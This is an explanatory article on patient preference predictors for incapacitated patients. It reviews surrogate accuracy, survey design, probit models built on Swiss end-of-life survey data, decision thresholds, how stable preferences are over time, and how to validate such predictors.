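# Predicting Patients' Treatment Preferences from Demographic Data: Accuracy and Individual Values

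## Deciding for patients who cannot speak for themselves

A demographic predictor is a model that estimates a patient's treatment preferences from the stated preferences of people of similar age, sex, education, region or religion. Bioethicists have proposed such models mainly for incapacitated patients, who cannot currently understand, weigh and communicate a decision about their treatment. The best-known proposal is the patient preference predictor (PPP), which Annette Rid and David Wendler put forward under that name in 2014.

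Suppose a woman is in a coma after a major stroke and breathes only with a machine. After a few months, her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. If her heart stops, the staff can attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) to restart it, or they can let her die. They need to know which to do before it happens, but she left no instructions. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, a prognosis somewhat bleaker than hers. The remaining quarter did not give that answer, and her stroke doesn't show which group she belongs to.

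Incapacity is common in hospitals. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when a key decision about their care had to be made, and reviews that found an average of 40 to 45% among psychiatric inpatients. Some of these people regain capacity, as patients with delirium or a head injury often do, but the decision may have to be made before then.

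### Who decides, and by what standard

Capacity depends on the decision at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* notes that a person in the early stages of dementia or a similar condition may be too confused to compare two operations but still able to manage her own day. The American Medical Association (AMA) code of ethics therefore asks physicians to involve patients with impaired capacity as far as they can take part, even if they have already named someone else to decide, but the woman in the coma cannot take part at all.

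If she had planned for this, she might have left an advance directive, a statement made while she still had capacity about her treatment wishes or who should decide for her. The AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022) defines the term broadly to include spoken as well as written statements, and informal guidance as well as documents with statutory force. Some directives only name a decision-maker. Others, often called living wills, give instructions, such as the Stanford entry's example, "Do not prolong my life if I enter persistent vegetative state." In the United States, the *Quinlan* and *Cruzan* court cases helped secure the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, and since 1990 federal law has required that patients be told they can write a directive.

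Most people never write an advance directive. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, add that the directives people do complete often give no clear guidance for the situation that arises. Better drafting can't easily fix this, because nobody can foresee every combination of illness, treatment and prognosis.

If a patient has no usable directive, a surrogate decides, usually a relative. A surrogate the patient chose, such as through a power of attorney for health care, has priority. Otherwise physicians turn to family or close associates, and most US states set an order among relatives by law. The surrogate then follows one of two standards.

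Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. The AMA lists the evidence a surrogate can use: preferences in a directive or the medical record, the patient's views about how life should be lived, how she told her life story, and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. The moral basis is continued respect for the autonomy the patient had when she could make her own decisions.

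Under the best interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient. The AMA says to consider the pain the intervention would cause, its likely benefit, any impairment it might leave, and quality of life as the patient experiences it. Surrogates and courts have mostly used this standard when they know little about the patient, so in practice they have tended to choose what a reasonable person would want, emphasizing general goods such as comfort and restored function.

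The orthodox order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, runs as follows:

1. Follow a directive that contains instructions, if there is one.
2. Failing that, use substituted judgment, working from what is known of the patient's past decisions and values.
3. Use best interests only if substituted judgment is impossible, either because nobody knows the patient's values or because the patient never had capacity in the first place.

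The first step gives no answer for the stroke patient, so her family would be asked to attempt the second, substituted judgment. This is difficult because substituted judgment sets a goal, choosing what she would have chosen, without a method for reaching it. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues describe a case where this goes badly. S, a married woman of 26, suffers a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, living on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue, so at least one side is wrong about her wishes.

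The best-interests standard does not always settle the choice either. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that in many of these cases no option is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would trade, for example, a longer life against a better one. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) also note in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that getting what one prefers is often taken as strong evidence of well-being, or even as part of it. So a surrogate applying the best-interests standard still has a reason to ask what the patient would have wanted.

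A patient's earlier wishes can conflict with her present interests. Suppose a woman who prized her intellect writes that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia, no longer cares about her intellect, and enjoys gardening and music. The orthodox order favours her earlier wishes. Ronald Dworkin defended that priority by arguing that only the earlier self was capable of autonomy. Agnieszka Jaworska disagreed, arguing that a patient who can still value things keeps her authority, even if she needs help to act on those values. The conflict does not arise for a patient in a permanent coma, who has no new interests, but it does for many patients with dementia. Knowing exactly what the earlier self would have chosen would not settle it.

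### How often surrogates are right

One reason for relying on families is the belief that they know what the patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, pooled the results of studies that had tested this belief.

In these studies, researchers recruit a person who still has capacity and the person who would act as their surrogate. They describe a situation in which the first person could not decide and ask that person whether they would want a given treatment, such as CPR or a ventilator. The surrogate is questioned separately and predicts the answer. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's answers. The stroke case above comes from one of these scenarios, in which the respondent imagines being the person in the coma and says what the doctor should do if the heart stops.

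The scenarios have to be hypothetical because patients cannot say what they want at the moment of incapacity, when it would be ideal to compare their wishes with the surrogate's decision. Earp and colleagues consider the ways around this and find that none fully works. There may be no earlier record of the patient's wishes, and a patient who dies after treatment stops can never confirm the choice. Even a patient who recovers may give a different answer from the one she would have given before falling ill. Testing a statistical model involves the same problem, so researchers use the survey method for models as well as surrogates.

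The review covered 16 studies, in which 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs gave 19,526 paired responses to 151 scenarios. More than nine in ten of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time.

Surrogates were wrong in about one case in three. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, and Rid and Wendler describe surrogates as only somewhat better than chance. Chance is also a low standard wherever most people give the same answer. But the overall figure averages over easy and hard questions. On a subset that leaned towards the patient's current health and familiar situations such as coma and CPR, Shalowitz and colleagues found surrogates right about 78% of the time, so the stroke patient's family might do better than that average suggests. The overall figure also gives equal weight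 to two quite different mistakes: treating someone who would have refused, and letting someone die who would have wanted treatment.

In the studies that tested it, surrogates chosen by patients predicted treatment preferences no more accurately than next of kin assigned by the legal order of relatives. Studies also found no gain in accuracy when patients and surrogates had discussed those preferences beforehand. In several studies, doctors predicted patients' preferences less accurately than surrogates did.

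Later research has done little to show that planning and discussion make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 article on what older adults know of their partners' end-of-life wishes, cites an earlier study of a diverse group of couples in which taking part in advance care planning did not significantly predict how accurately people reported a partner's preferences. Talking did seem to make surrogates less likely to answer that they did not know, which suggests that it makes people readier to give an answer without making the answer more accurate.

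This evidence counts against the idea that surrogates are inaccurate only because patients have failed to prepare them. Conversations may still help a family in ways that a match rate does not measure. A surrogate who has heard the patient name one treatment she would refuse may also be right about that treatment but no more accurate on the rest of a questionnaire.

Why surrogates misjudge patients' preferences remains unclear, and Shalowitz and colleagues said in 2007 that they did not know. Relatives may attribute their own values to the patient. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, October 2026) describes a *JAMA Network Open* study in which surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about quality of life with dementia, seemed to shape what they recommended for patients with dementia.

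It is also unclear how well the 68% figure applies to real decisions. Shalowitz and colleagues suspected that it was too high, because a relative at the bedside has to absorb difficult medical facts while stressed and grieving. It could also be too low, since a real surrogate can question the doctors and take time over one decision, whereas a study participant works through a list. No one has a good way to measure either effect.

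### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues ended their 2006 review by calling for research into other ways of predicting preferences, and a year later they proposed one, which they called a "population-based treatment indicator". In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia, and the question is whether he should have antibiotics. If nobody knows his wishes, current practice is to ask a relative to predict them. With the indicator, the clinician would enter his condition and characteristics into a computer, which would compare them with a database of other people's stated preferences and estimate how likely he would be to want antibiotics. They argued that if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 did not want antibiotics in that situation, this would be strong evidence that he would not want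 them either.

The 90% figure is an illustration, and no such data existed. The version that Shalowitz and colleagues could assemble from published surveys used only the patient's prognosis and no personal characteristics. Even this crude rule matched surrogates' accuracy in the scenarios where they could compare the two, and they expected characteristics such as religion, age and gender to improve it. They stressed that the indicator does not assume that everyone in a group wants the same thing. It would include only characteristics that the data linked to preferences and take into account how strong each link was, and it would sometimes be wrong.

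They suggested three ways to use it:

- **Informing the surrogate.** The family still decides, but learns what similar patients tend to prefer.
- **Replacing the surrogate.** When the patient's wishes are unknown, the decision follows the prediction. The authors called this the more radical option.
- **Letting people choose in advance.** Competent adults state in a directive whether they would rather have a named surrogate or the indicator decide for them. Since many people never write a directive, some default would still be necessary.

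The third use depends on the same paperwork whose absence created the problem, so it could meet only part of the need. Rid and Wendler developed the first use in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (2014). They proposed that clinicians and surrogates use the patient preference predictor (PPP) when making decisions together, hoping to bring treatment closer to patients' wishes and to lighten the burden on families. In a companion paper on feasibility, they proposed a representative survey of adults and a statistical model that would link people's characteristics to the treatment they would want if incapacitated. For example, a college-educated woman of 57 might be unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The model would estimate her preference from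 her age, education, other characteristics and condition.

Rid and Wendler reserved prediction for cases in which it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment would serve her best. They left open how much weight the prediction should carry in those cases. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler described three roles, which do not exactly match the three uses from 2007. The prediction could be an aid to discussion, a "weak default" that stands unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default" that stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

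In the orthodox order, a PPP belongs at the second step because it estimates what the patient would have chosen, and a clear directive overrides it. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions...*, sets out the intuitive argument for using PPPs. Directives and surrogates have moral standing because they are ways of finding out what the patient would have decided. A PPP is another way to do this, so it ought to have the same kind of standing.

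The argument is strongest when there is no family to ask. Sharadin discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He can no longer swallow or speak, and his airway may soon close. His wife died long ago, and he has no children, other relatives or friends. He is therefore an unrepresented patient, meaning one who is incapacitated and has no directive or available surrogate. The AMA advises consulting an ethics committee in such cases. His doctors must decide whether to give him a feeding tube and a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe to let him breathe. One of them has read that Black patients tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether they should conclude that Mr T would want both procedures. An oncologist on the team doubts that they can use population data to answer a question about one man.

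Proponents of demographic predictors argue that if group data identify a patient's own choice more often than the available alternatives do, using them is a way of respecting that patient. Critics answer that a guess based on other people's preferences leaves out the patient's own values and reasons, and can fail to respect the patient even when it is correct.

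## Collecting people's preferences and computing a prediction

In their feasibility paper, Rid and Wendler planned in detail the survey that a demographic predictor would need, but left the choice of statistical methods open. A smaller Swiss survey shows what such data look like. In *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023) analysed how 1,430 people aged 58 and over answered three questions about treatment. They were studying how preferences vary across the population, not building a predictor, but a predictor could use the same kind of regression.

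### Whom to ask

Rid and Wendler expect a representative sample to be difficult to recruit. Clinicians would use the predictor when a patient's wishes are unclear, which often happens because the patient preferred not to talk about incapacity or death. If people like that also decline the survey, the sample will underrepresent the patients who most need the predictor.

The Swiss researchers, Vilpert and colleagues, added a paper questionnaire to an existing study, the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, in 2019 and 2020. Of the 2,005 people interviewed, 94.3% also filled in the questionnaire. This response rate is encouraging, but these people had already agreed to take part in a long-running study, which had last recruited new Swiss members in 2011. The researchers then excluded about a quarter of the respondents, a few because they were under 58 and the rest because they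 had left a relevant item blank. They also warn that the sample may under-represent very ill people and nursing-home residents, who are the most likely to face these decisions soon.

### Which situations to describe

Researchers already had two ways of asking people about treatment in advance. In the older questionnaires, they specify a health state, such as coma or Alzheimer's disease, and ask about named treatments one by one. Rid and Wendler object that these questions leave out what the treatment would achieve. For example, a researcher might state that Alzheimer's disease has no cure, then ask about surgery for a life-threatening gallbladder infection without giving the outlook after surgery.

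A 2002 instrument called WALT (Willingness to Accept Life-Sustaining Treatment) instead describes how burdensome the treatment is, what state it might leave the patient in, how likely that state is and how long it would last. A respondent might have to decide whether to accept a month or more in hospital, including intensive care, with a 50% chance of severe cognitive impairment for at least a year afterwards. Rid and Wendler prefer this approach because those features strongly influence what people choose. But they find WALT too coarse, because it has only two levels of burden and allows at most two outcomes. It also omits the patient's mental state before treatment, which matters because a confused patient may find treatment much harder to bear.

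Their own scenarios would specify five things:

1. How impaired the patient's thinking is before treatment: moderately, severely, or completely or nearly so.
2. How much burden and risk the whole package of tests, treatment and rehabilitation involves.
3. The possible final outcomes, from excellent condition to death, in terms of physical function, thinking and pain.
4. The chance of each outcome, in words and as a percentage range.
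5. How long each outcome would last, from under a month to the rest of a normal lifespan.

In one example, the patient is unconscious and could have high-burden treatment. With it, she would have a good chance of returning to good condition for a normal lifespan, a low chance of spending 6 to 12 months in poor condition, and a slight chance of dying. Without it, she would receive palliative care and die. Respondents would rate how much they wanted the treatment and how strongly they felt about it. They could also record objections to specific treatments, such as blood products. Giving the chances in both words and numbers is sensible, since two people can interpret "a slight chance" differently.

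These categories can be combined in millions of ways, but Rid and Wendler think 10 to 20 scenarios would be enough if researchers chose common and difficult cases in which people's answers differ. Real patients will often fall between the scenarios, and clinicians may disagree about whether an impairment is moderate or severe. Rid and Wendler argue that many of the missing details won't matter. For example, if a treatment is easy to bear and has about an 80% chance of restoring good health, many people will not care how the other 20% is divided among the remaining outcomes.

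The Swiss questions were much simpler. Vilpert and colleagues adapted them from the advance directive form that the Swiss Medical Association used until 2022. The CPR question began, "Imagine that you experience a cardiac and/or respiratory arrest." Respondents then chose whether they would wish to be resuscitated. Of the 1,430 respondents, 58.6% chose resuscitation.

Another question described a person incapacitated by an accident, a stroke or a heart attack, whom doctors thought very unlikely to regain mental capacity. 92.2% chose to refuse life-prolonging treatment. The wording may have encouraged that answer, because the only option for refusing was to "forgo all measures which would only serve to prolong your life and suffering", and the option for treatment was to request it "despite the poor outlook".

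Adding the two percentages shows that at least half of the respondents both wanted CPR and refused life-prolonging treatment. These answers may be consistent, because the CPR question gave no state of health, and Vilpert and colleagues suggest that people may have pictured their current health, which was mostly good. *I Wish I Knew*, the article on partners' knowledge discussed earlier, used the same questionnaire and describes the CPR question as referring to respondents' current health, although the printed question does not mention it. In most population surveys that ask about CPR for someone with terminal cancer or advanced dementia, people largely refuse it.

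For the stroke patient in the coma, the prediction could depend on which question is used. A model fitted to the CPR answers might well predict that she would want CPR, while a model fitted to the answers about permanent incapacity, which is clearly closer to her case, would almost certainly predict refusal. The directives, which have been legally binding in Switzerland since 2013, have the same ambiguity, because when someone ticked the CPR box on the old form, her doctors had to guess what state of health she had in mind.

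Differences in wording also make it hard to pool surveys. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of 5,373 older Americans would reject all life-prolonging treatment in scenarios of severe pain or severe disability. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a systematic review, found that roughly half of patients were interested in such treatment. Because the questions varied so much between studies, the review recommends reading each result in its own clinical and cultural context. Anyone who merged these datasets without recording the scenarios could mistake a difference in wording for a difference between groups.

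### What to record about each person

Rid and Wendler's draft survey has 110 to 130 questions, and 83 of them are about the respondent rather than treatment. Only 13 of these cover sociodemographic facts such as age, sex, race, education, income, marital status and children. Others cover everyday functioning, depression, social support, religion, political views, attitudes to death, and experience of hospitals or of incapacitated people. Six more are about general goals, such as whether to prolong life at the expense of its quality.

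A characteristic is useful only if someone can supply it when the patient is unconscious. Hospital staff can usually find out her age and sex. Her fear of suffering at the end of life may be a better guide to her wishes, but her family may not know how strong it was. They may also attribute their own religious attitudes to her, and entering those into the model would reintroduce the kind of bias it is supposed to avoid. Rid and Wendler are somewhat reassured by earlier studies that linked preferences to age, sex and race, which are all easy to establish. However, using race or religion as an input raises separate questions of fairness.

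The list of predictors will probably omit some useful ones because nobody would think to ask about them. Rid and Wendler give the example that owning a pet or liking the colour yellow could turn out to correlate with wanting maximal treatment.

The Swiss analysis used a much shorter list: sex, age group, education, partner, children, financial difficulty, urban or rural home, language region, prayer, self-rated health, and limits in daily activities.

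### From answers to a probability

Vilpert and colleagues used probit regression, a standard method for outcomes with two possible values. The model gives each person a score by adding up a contribution from each of their characteristics, then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(wants CPR) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

Each x records a characteristic, for example 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Each b is a weight, and fitting the model means finding the weights that make people's answers most probable. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that converts a score of 0 into a probability of 50%, 1 into about 84% and −1 into about 16%. Logistic regression, the main alternative, uses the curve 1/(1 + e^−score) instead and usually gives very similar probabilities.

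The weights are hard to interpret because the same change in score moves the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0 or 100%. Vilpert and colleagues therefore report average partial effects. To get the effect of being a woman, the software computes each respondent's probability twice, once as if the respondent were a woman and once as if the respondent were a man, with all other characteristics unchanged. The effect is the average difference between the two, in percentage points. The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

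| Characteristic | Compared with | Effect on wanting CPR | Effect on wanting life-prolonging treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | Man | −11.2 (−16.2 to −6.3) | −4.3 (−7.3 to −1.4) |
| Aged 65–74 | Aged 58–64 | −10.1 (−16.3 to −4.0) | −3.8 (−7.6 to −0.1) |
| Aged 75 or over | Aged 58–64 | −20.4 (−27.3 to −13.5) | −4.0 (−8.0 to 0.0) |
| No partner | Partner | −8.2 (−14.4 to −1.9) | +4.3 (0.5 to 8.1) |
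| Tertiary education | Basic education | +10.3 (1.5 to 19.1) | −4.1 (−9.5 to 1.4) |
| Italian-speaking region | German-speaking region | +24.8 (15.2 to 34.3) | +17.7 (4.0 to 31.4) |
| Prays at least sometimes | Never prays | +5.6 (0.1 to 11.1) | +0.5 (−2.5 to 3.5) |
| Very good or excellent health | Poor or fair health | +12.0 (4.0 to 20.0) | −1.9 (−6.3 to 2.5) |

A woman of 80 who does not live with a partner should be about 40 percentage points less likely to want CPR than a man of 60 who does, if they are otherwise alike. The effects of sex, age and partnership add up to 11.2 + 20.4 + 8.2 = 39.8 points.

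A rough calculation also gives each of them a probability. The sample averages 58.6%, but it contains many women, older people and people without partners, who lower the average. Correcting for those effects in proportion to each group's share of the sample gives about 78% for the man and about 38% for the woman, if both are otherwise average.

Adding average effects gives an approximation, because a probit model adds scores, not percentages. Vilpert and colleagues do not report the weights, but the published effects imply that the woman's score is roughly 1.1 lower than the man's. If his other characteristics give him a predicted probability of 80%, hers is about 40%, close to the result of adding the average effects. If they give him 95%, hers is about 71%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. Someone building a predictor for real patients would use the weights themselves.

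The estimates are also uncertain. If the errors in the three effects are independent, the 95% range for the 40-point gap is about 29 to 50 points. The age groups are crude, so a woman's predicted chance of wanting CPR drops by about 10 points on her 75th birthday. Entering age in years would remove that sudden drop.

The 40-point difference applies only to two people who are alike in everything else. People of 80 tend to be in worse health than people of 60, and people in worse health are also more likely to refuse CPR, so two typical strangers who match these descriptions would probably differ by more than 40 points.

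### From a probability to a yes or no

Deciding whether to attempt CPR requires turning the probability into a yes or no. The simplest rule is to predict yes at 50% or above, which gives a yes for the man and a no for the woman. If the probabilities are right, this rule makes the fewest mistakes, but it is still wrong for about 22% of men like him and 38% of women like her.

A 50% cut-off also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that letting someone die who wanted CPR is k times as bad as resuscitating someone who did not. If p is the probability that the patient wants CPR, attempting it has an expected harm of 1 − p and withholding it has an expected harm of k × p, so attempting CPR is better when p is above 1/(1 + k). With k = 3, the cut-off falls to 25%, and the woman, at 38%, would get CPR. Someone who thinks unwanted resuscitation is three times as bad as letting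 someone die who wanted CPR would set the cut-off at 75%, and the man's probability is only just above that.

No survey can determine k by itself, but Rid and Wendler's question about the strength of preferences would help. If most people who refuse CPR feel strongly about it and most who accept it don't, there is a case for a higher cut-off. The Swiss tick-boxes don't record how strongly people feel.

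The cut-off hardly matters for the question about permanent incapacity. Only 7.8% of respondents wanted life-prolonging treatment, and the effects in the table imply a figure of about a quarter even in the Italian-speaking region, so a model with a 50% cut-off would predict refusal for almost everyone. On the third Swiss question, 59.2% said they would accept reduced awareness in exchange for the best relief of unbearable pain and other symptoms. Answers were as evenly split as on CPR, but sex, age and partnership had no clear effect on them. Demographics are therefore most useful for a question like CPR, where people disagree and their answers partly vary by group. Other researchers have since trained machine-learning models on Swiss data.

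### Small groups

The largest effect in the table relies on only 48 respondents from the Italian-speaking region, compared with 1,037 from the German-speaking region. The Italian-speaking group does seem more likely to want CPR, but the interval of 15 to 34 points, though well above zero, is wide. The estimate for life-prolonging treatment depends on perhaps a dozen Italian-speaking respondents who wanted it.

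The survey may have included only a handful of 80-year-old single women from the Italian-speaking region, but the model can still produce a probability for such a woman. It adds the region's weight to the same weights for sex, age and partnership that it uses for every region. This works if being old or female shifts the score by the same amount in every region. If older women in the Italian-speaking region differ from that pattern, the prediction won't reflect that.

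A builder can add interaction terms, which let the effect of one characteristic depend on another, but estimating them takes many more respondents. Rid and Wendler could not say how large their own survey should be, partly because they did not know whether such interactions exist. An earlier study had found one between race and education, but it lost statistical significance after adjustment for other variables. If a pilot study found none, the survey would need considerably fewer respondents. Sample size would largely determine the survey's cost, and Rid and Wendler guessed that developing the whole system would cost up to several tens of millions of dollars.

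A large sample can also be unbalanced. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, analysed the CPR question for 1,469 people from the same Swiss survey and weighted the answers to match the older population. They estimated that 65.2% wanted CPR, compared with 58.6% in the other analysis. The weighting probably explains most of the difference, since the two samples overlap almost entirely. A predictor fitted to the unweighted answers could start with an estimate several percentage points too low for everyone.

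### Whether people give the same answer twice

Scott Kim, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, argued in 2014 that people's preferences about future treatment are only 60 to 80% reliable, and that nobody can validate a PPP beyond that limit. Surrogates' average accuracy of 68% falls within this range. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues accept that surrogates may already have reached the upper limit of accuracy, but reply that the only way to find out is to build a full-scale predictor and compare it with current practice.

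Reviews of the stability of preferences seem at first to disagree. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of 24 comparable studies. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

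Much of this disagreement may come from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after even one change, and some studies asked up to seven times. Among the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answer. Suppose that everyone has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 11% of the time, through mood or inattention. About 20% of people would then change their answer over two rounds and about 45% would change at least once over five, so the same people would look less stable in a longer study.

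Kim's limit also seems a little too strict under this simple model. If 80% of people repeat their answer, a predictor that always gave each person's settled view would match 89% of their answers. If 60% do, it would match about 72%. These higher limits apply only if the changes are random slips. Murali and colleagues found that changes were often associated with patients' health, emotional state or understanding of their prognosis, which suggests that many patients really change their minds. In that case, someone has to decide which of a patient's answers the model should predict.

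The best evidence for stability comes from *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which compared the answers of about 600 people from a national sample of older Americans in 2012 and 2018. Asked about life-prolonging treatment at the end of life, 86% gave the same answer both times when they imagined severe disability, and 76% when they imagined severe pain. However, most people refused treatment in both scenarios, so a lot of this agreement would occur by chance. If the split in this group resembled the national one, two unrelated sets of answers would agree about 73% of the time for disability and 60% for pain.

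Refusals were much more stable than acceptances. Six years later, 92% of those who had first refused treatment refused it again in the disability scenario, and 86% did so in the pain scenario. Together with the overall figures, this implies that only about half of those who first accepted treatment accepted it again. Auriemma and colleagues also found that refusals were generally more stable. A model's prediction that someone would want treatment is therefore based on the less stable kind of answer.

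Nationally, the share of people accepting treatment barely changed, from 27.4% to 27.0% for pain and from 15.8% to 15.7% for disability. This supports Rid and Wendler's plan to update the survey only every 5 to 10 years. It also means the group averages behind a prediction can stay accurate while many people in the group change their answers.

Smaller studies of sick people found less stable preferences on the questions most relevant to CPR. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* examined frail older people and found that the importance they gave to extending life stayed stable in only 61%, compared with at least 80% for comfort, independence and the other goals. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues followed 104 patients whose oncologists expected them to live six months at most, in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*. Only about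 two thirds kept the same preferences, even over three months or less.

People who have written down their wishes may change them less often. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that 700 of 5,646 older Americans, about 12%, changed the choices in their living wills over several years. But people with living wills have usually thought about the subject, and revising a document takes more effort than giving an interviewer a new answer.

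It would help to know whose answers will stay the same. Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were less stable among older adults without serious illness than among inpatients and seriously ill outpatients. This is a problem for a population survey, since healthy people are the easiest to recruit. In the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, neither age nor gender predicted whose preferences would change. There is also little evidence about some of the people a predictor would need to cover. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found few studies that included people over 80 or from ethnic minorities. Where studies recorded ethnicity, 89% of participants were white.

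### Imagined situations and mistaken beliefs

People can answer consistently and still be wrong about what they would want. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes this as a problem of affective forecasting, or predicting one's own future feelings. Someone might consistently write that they would rather be dead than live with a serious spinal cord injury, yet many people with such an injury adapt to it. Earp and colleagues add that respondents may give the answer they think others will approve of, and that the same doubts apply to advance directives.

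Mistakes about medical facts are easier to measure. Meier and colleagues looked at the Swiss respondents' estimates of how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland was to survive until hospital discharge after CPR outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct band, 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR for themselves, after adjustment for age, sex, health and other characteristics. People who put survival above 50% were more than 20 points less likely to refuse than those who chose the correct band.

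If the false belief causes the preference, correcting it in the 90.7% who had it would lower the share wanting CPR by about 16 points, from 65% to 49%, and eliminate the clear majority for CPR. The survey can't establish cause, because people who want CPR may prefer to believe that it works. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers told patients the odds before asking, and most of those patients declined CPR. The Swiss question offered no alternative such as comfort care, so some people may have chosen CPR because refusing it seemed like being abandoned.

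Mistaken beliefs can also distort the demographic effects. Vilpert and colleagues note that people living without a partner seemed to know better how rarely CPR succeeds, and suggest this is one reason fewer of them wanted it. Part of the 8-point partnership effect may therefore reflect knowledge rather than values. A model fitted to these answers would be more likely to predict that a married patient wants CPR, partly because married respondents knew less about how rarely it works.

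Rid and Wendler want the survey to record considered preferences, so they propose informing respondents and countering known psychological biases before collecting answers. This should better show what people want when they understand the choice, but it also means the model predicts informed preferences, which a patient may not have held. The stroke patient may never have learned how rarely CPR succeeds, and her family may correctly remember that she always wanted doctors to try everything. A model trained on informed respondents could predict that she would refuse CPR, and her family could not know whether the facts would have changed her mind.

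## Testing the prediction against families and against the majority answer

A survey that records both characteristics and treatment preferences lets researchers test a predictor as well as build one. They hide a respondent's answer, predict it from her characteristics, and check whether they were right. An accuracy of 70% means little by itself, because it would be impressive on an evenly split question where families get 55% right but useless on a question where always guessing the majority answer is right 90% of the time.

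### What a fair test requires

Researchers should not test a model on the people whose answers they used to fit it, because part of its match with those answers is luck. If the four retired engineers in a survey all happened to refuse CPR, a flexible model could learn that retired engineers refuse CPR. This error, called overfitting, would improve its predictions for those four people but probably for nobody else.

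A prototype from Quebec illustrates how much overfitting can inflate a model's measured performance. Bravo, Bernier and Trottier, in *Éclairer la prise de décision substituée par des prédicteurs des préférences*, predicted whether people aged 65 and over would want medical assistance in dying if they lost capacity through advanced dementia. They measured performance with the concordance index, which considers every possible pair of one person who wants assistance in dying and one who does not, and is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to the person who wants it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The prototype scored 0.90 on the 311 people whose answers had set its weights. Using 100 random resamples of their data, the researchers estimated that it would score 0.84 on new people.

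The true figure may be even lower. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten people with the rarer answer for each weight estimated. Bravo and colleagues estimated 29 weights, so they needed at least 290 people who did not want assistance in dying, but they had about 75. Their model is also only partly demographic. One of its strongest inputs is whether the person would ask a doctor to honour an incapacitated relative's advance request for assistance in dying, which is close to the question the model is meant to answer. Among the sociodemographic facts, only age and religiosity clearly predicted the answer on their own. The researchers built the prototype to learn what makes such a tool difficult to develop and did not intend it for clinical use.

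Cross-validation is another common way to test a model on people whose answers were not used to fit it. In the fivefold version, researchers divide the respondents into five groups, fit the model to four of them and predict the answers of the fifth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. If the survey includes couples, as the Swiss one does, both partners should go into the same group. Otherwise a husband's answer may influence the prediction for his wife. Cross-validation tests the model only on people from the same survey, so it can't show how well the model would predict answers in another country or ten years later.

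A comparison between a model and families has to use the same patients and the same questions. Surrogates were right 68% of the time across all the scenarios in the 2006 review, but about 78% of the time on the easier ones that Shalowitz and colleagues selected a year later. If a model scored 73% on the easier scenarios, comparing it with the 68% figure would make it seem more accurate than surrogates, even though surrogates did better on those same scenarios.

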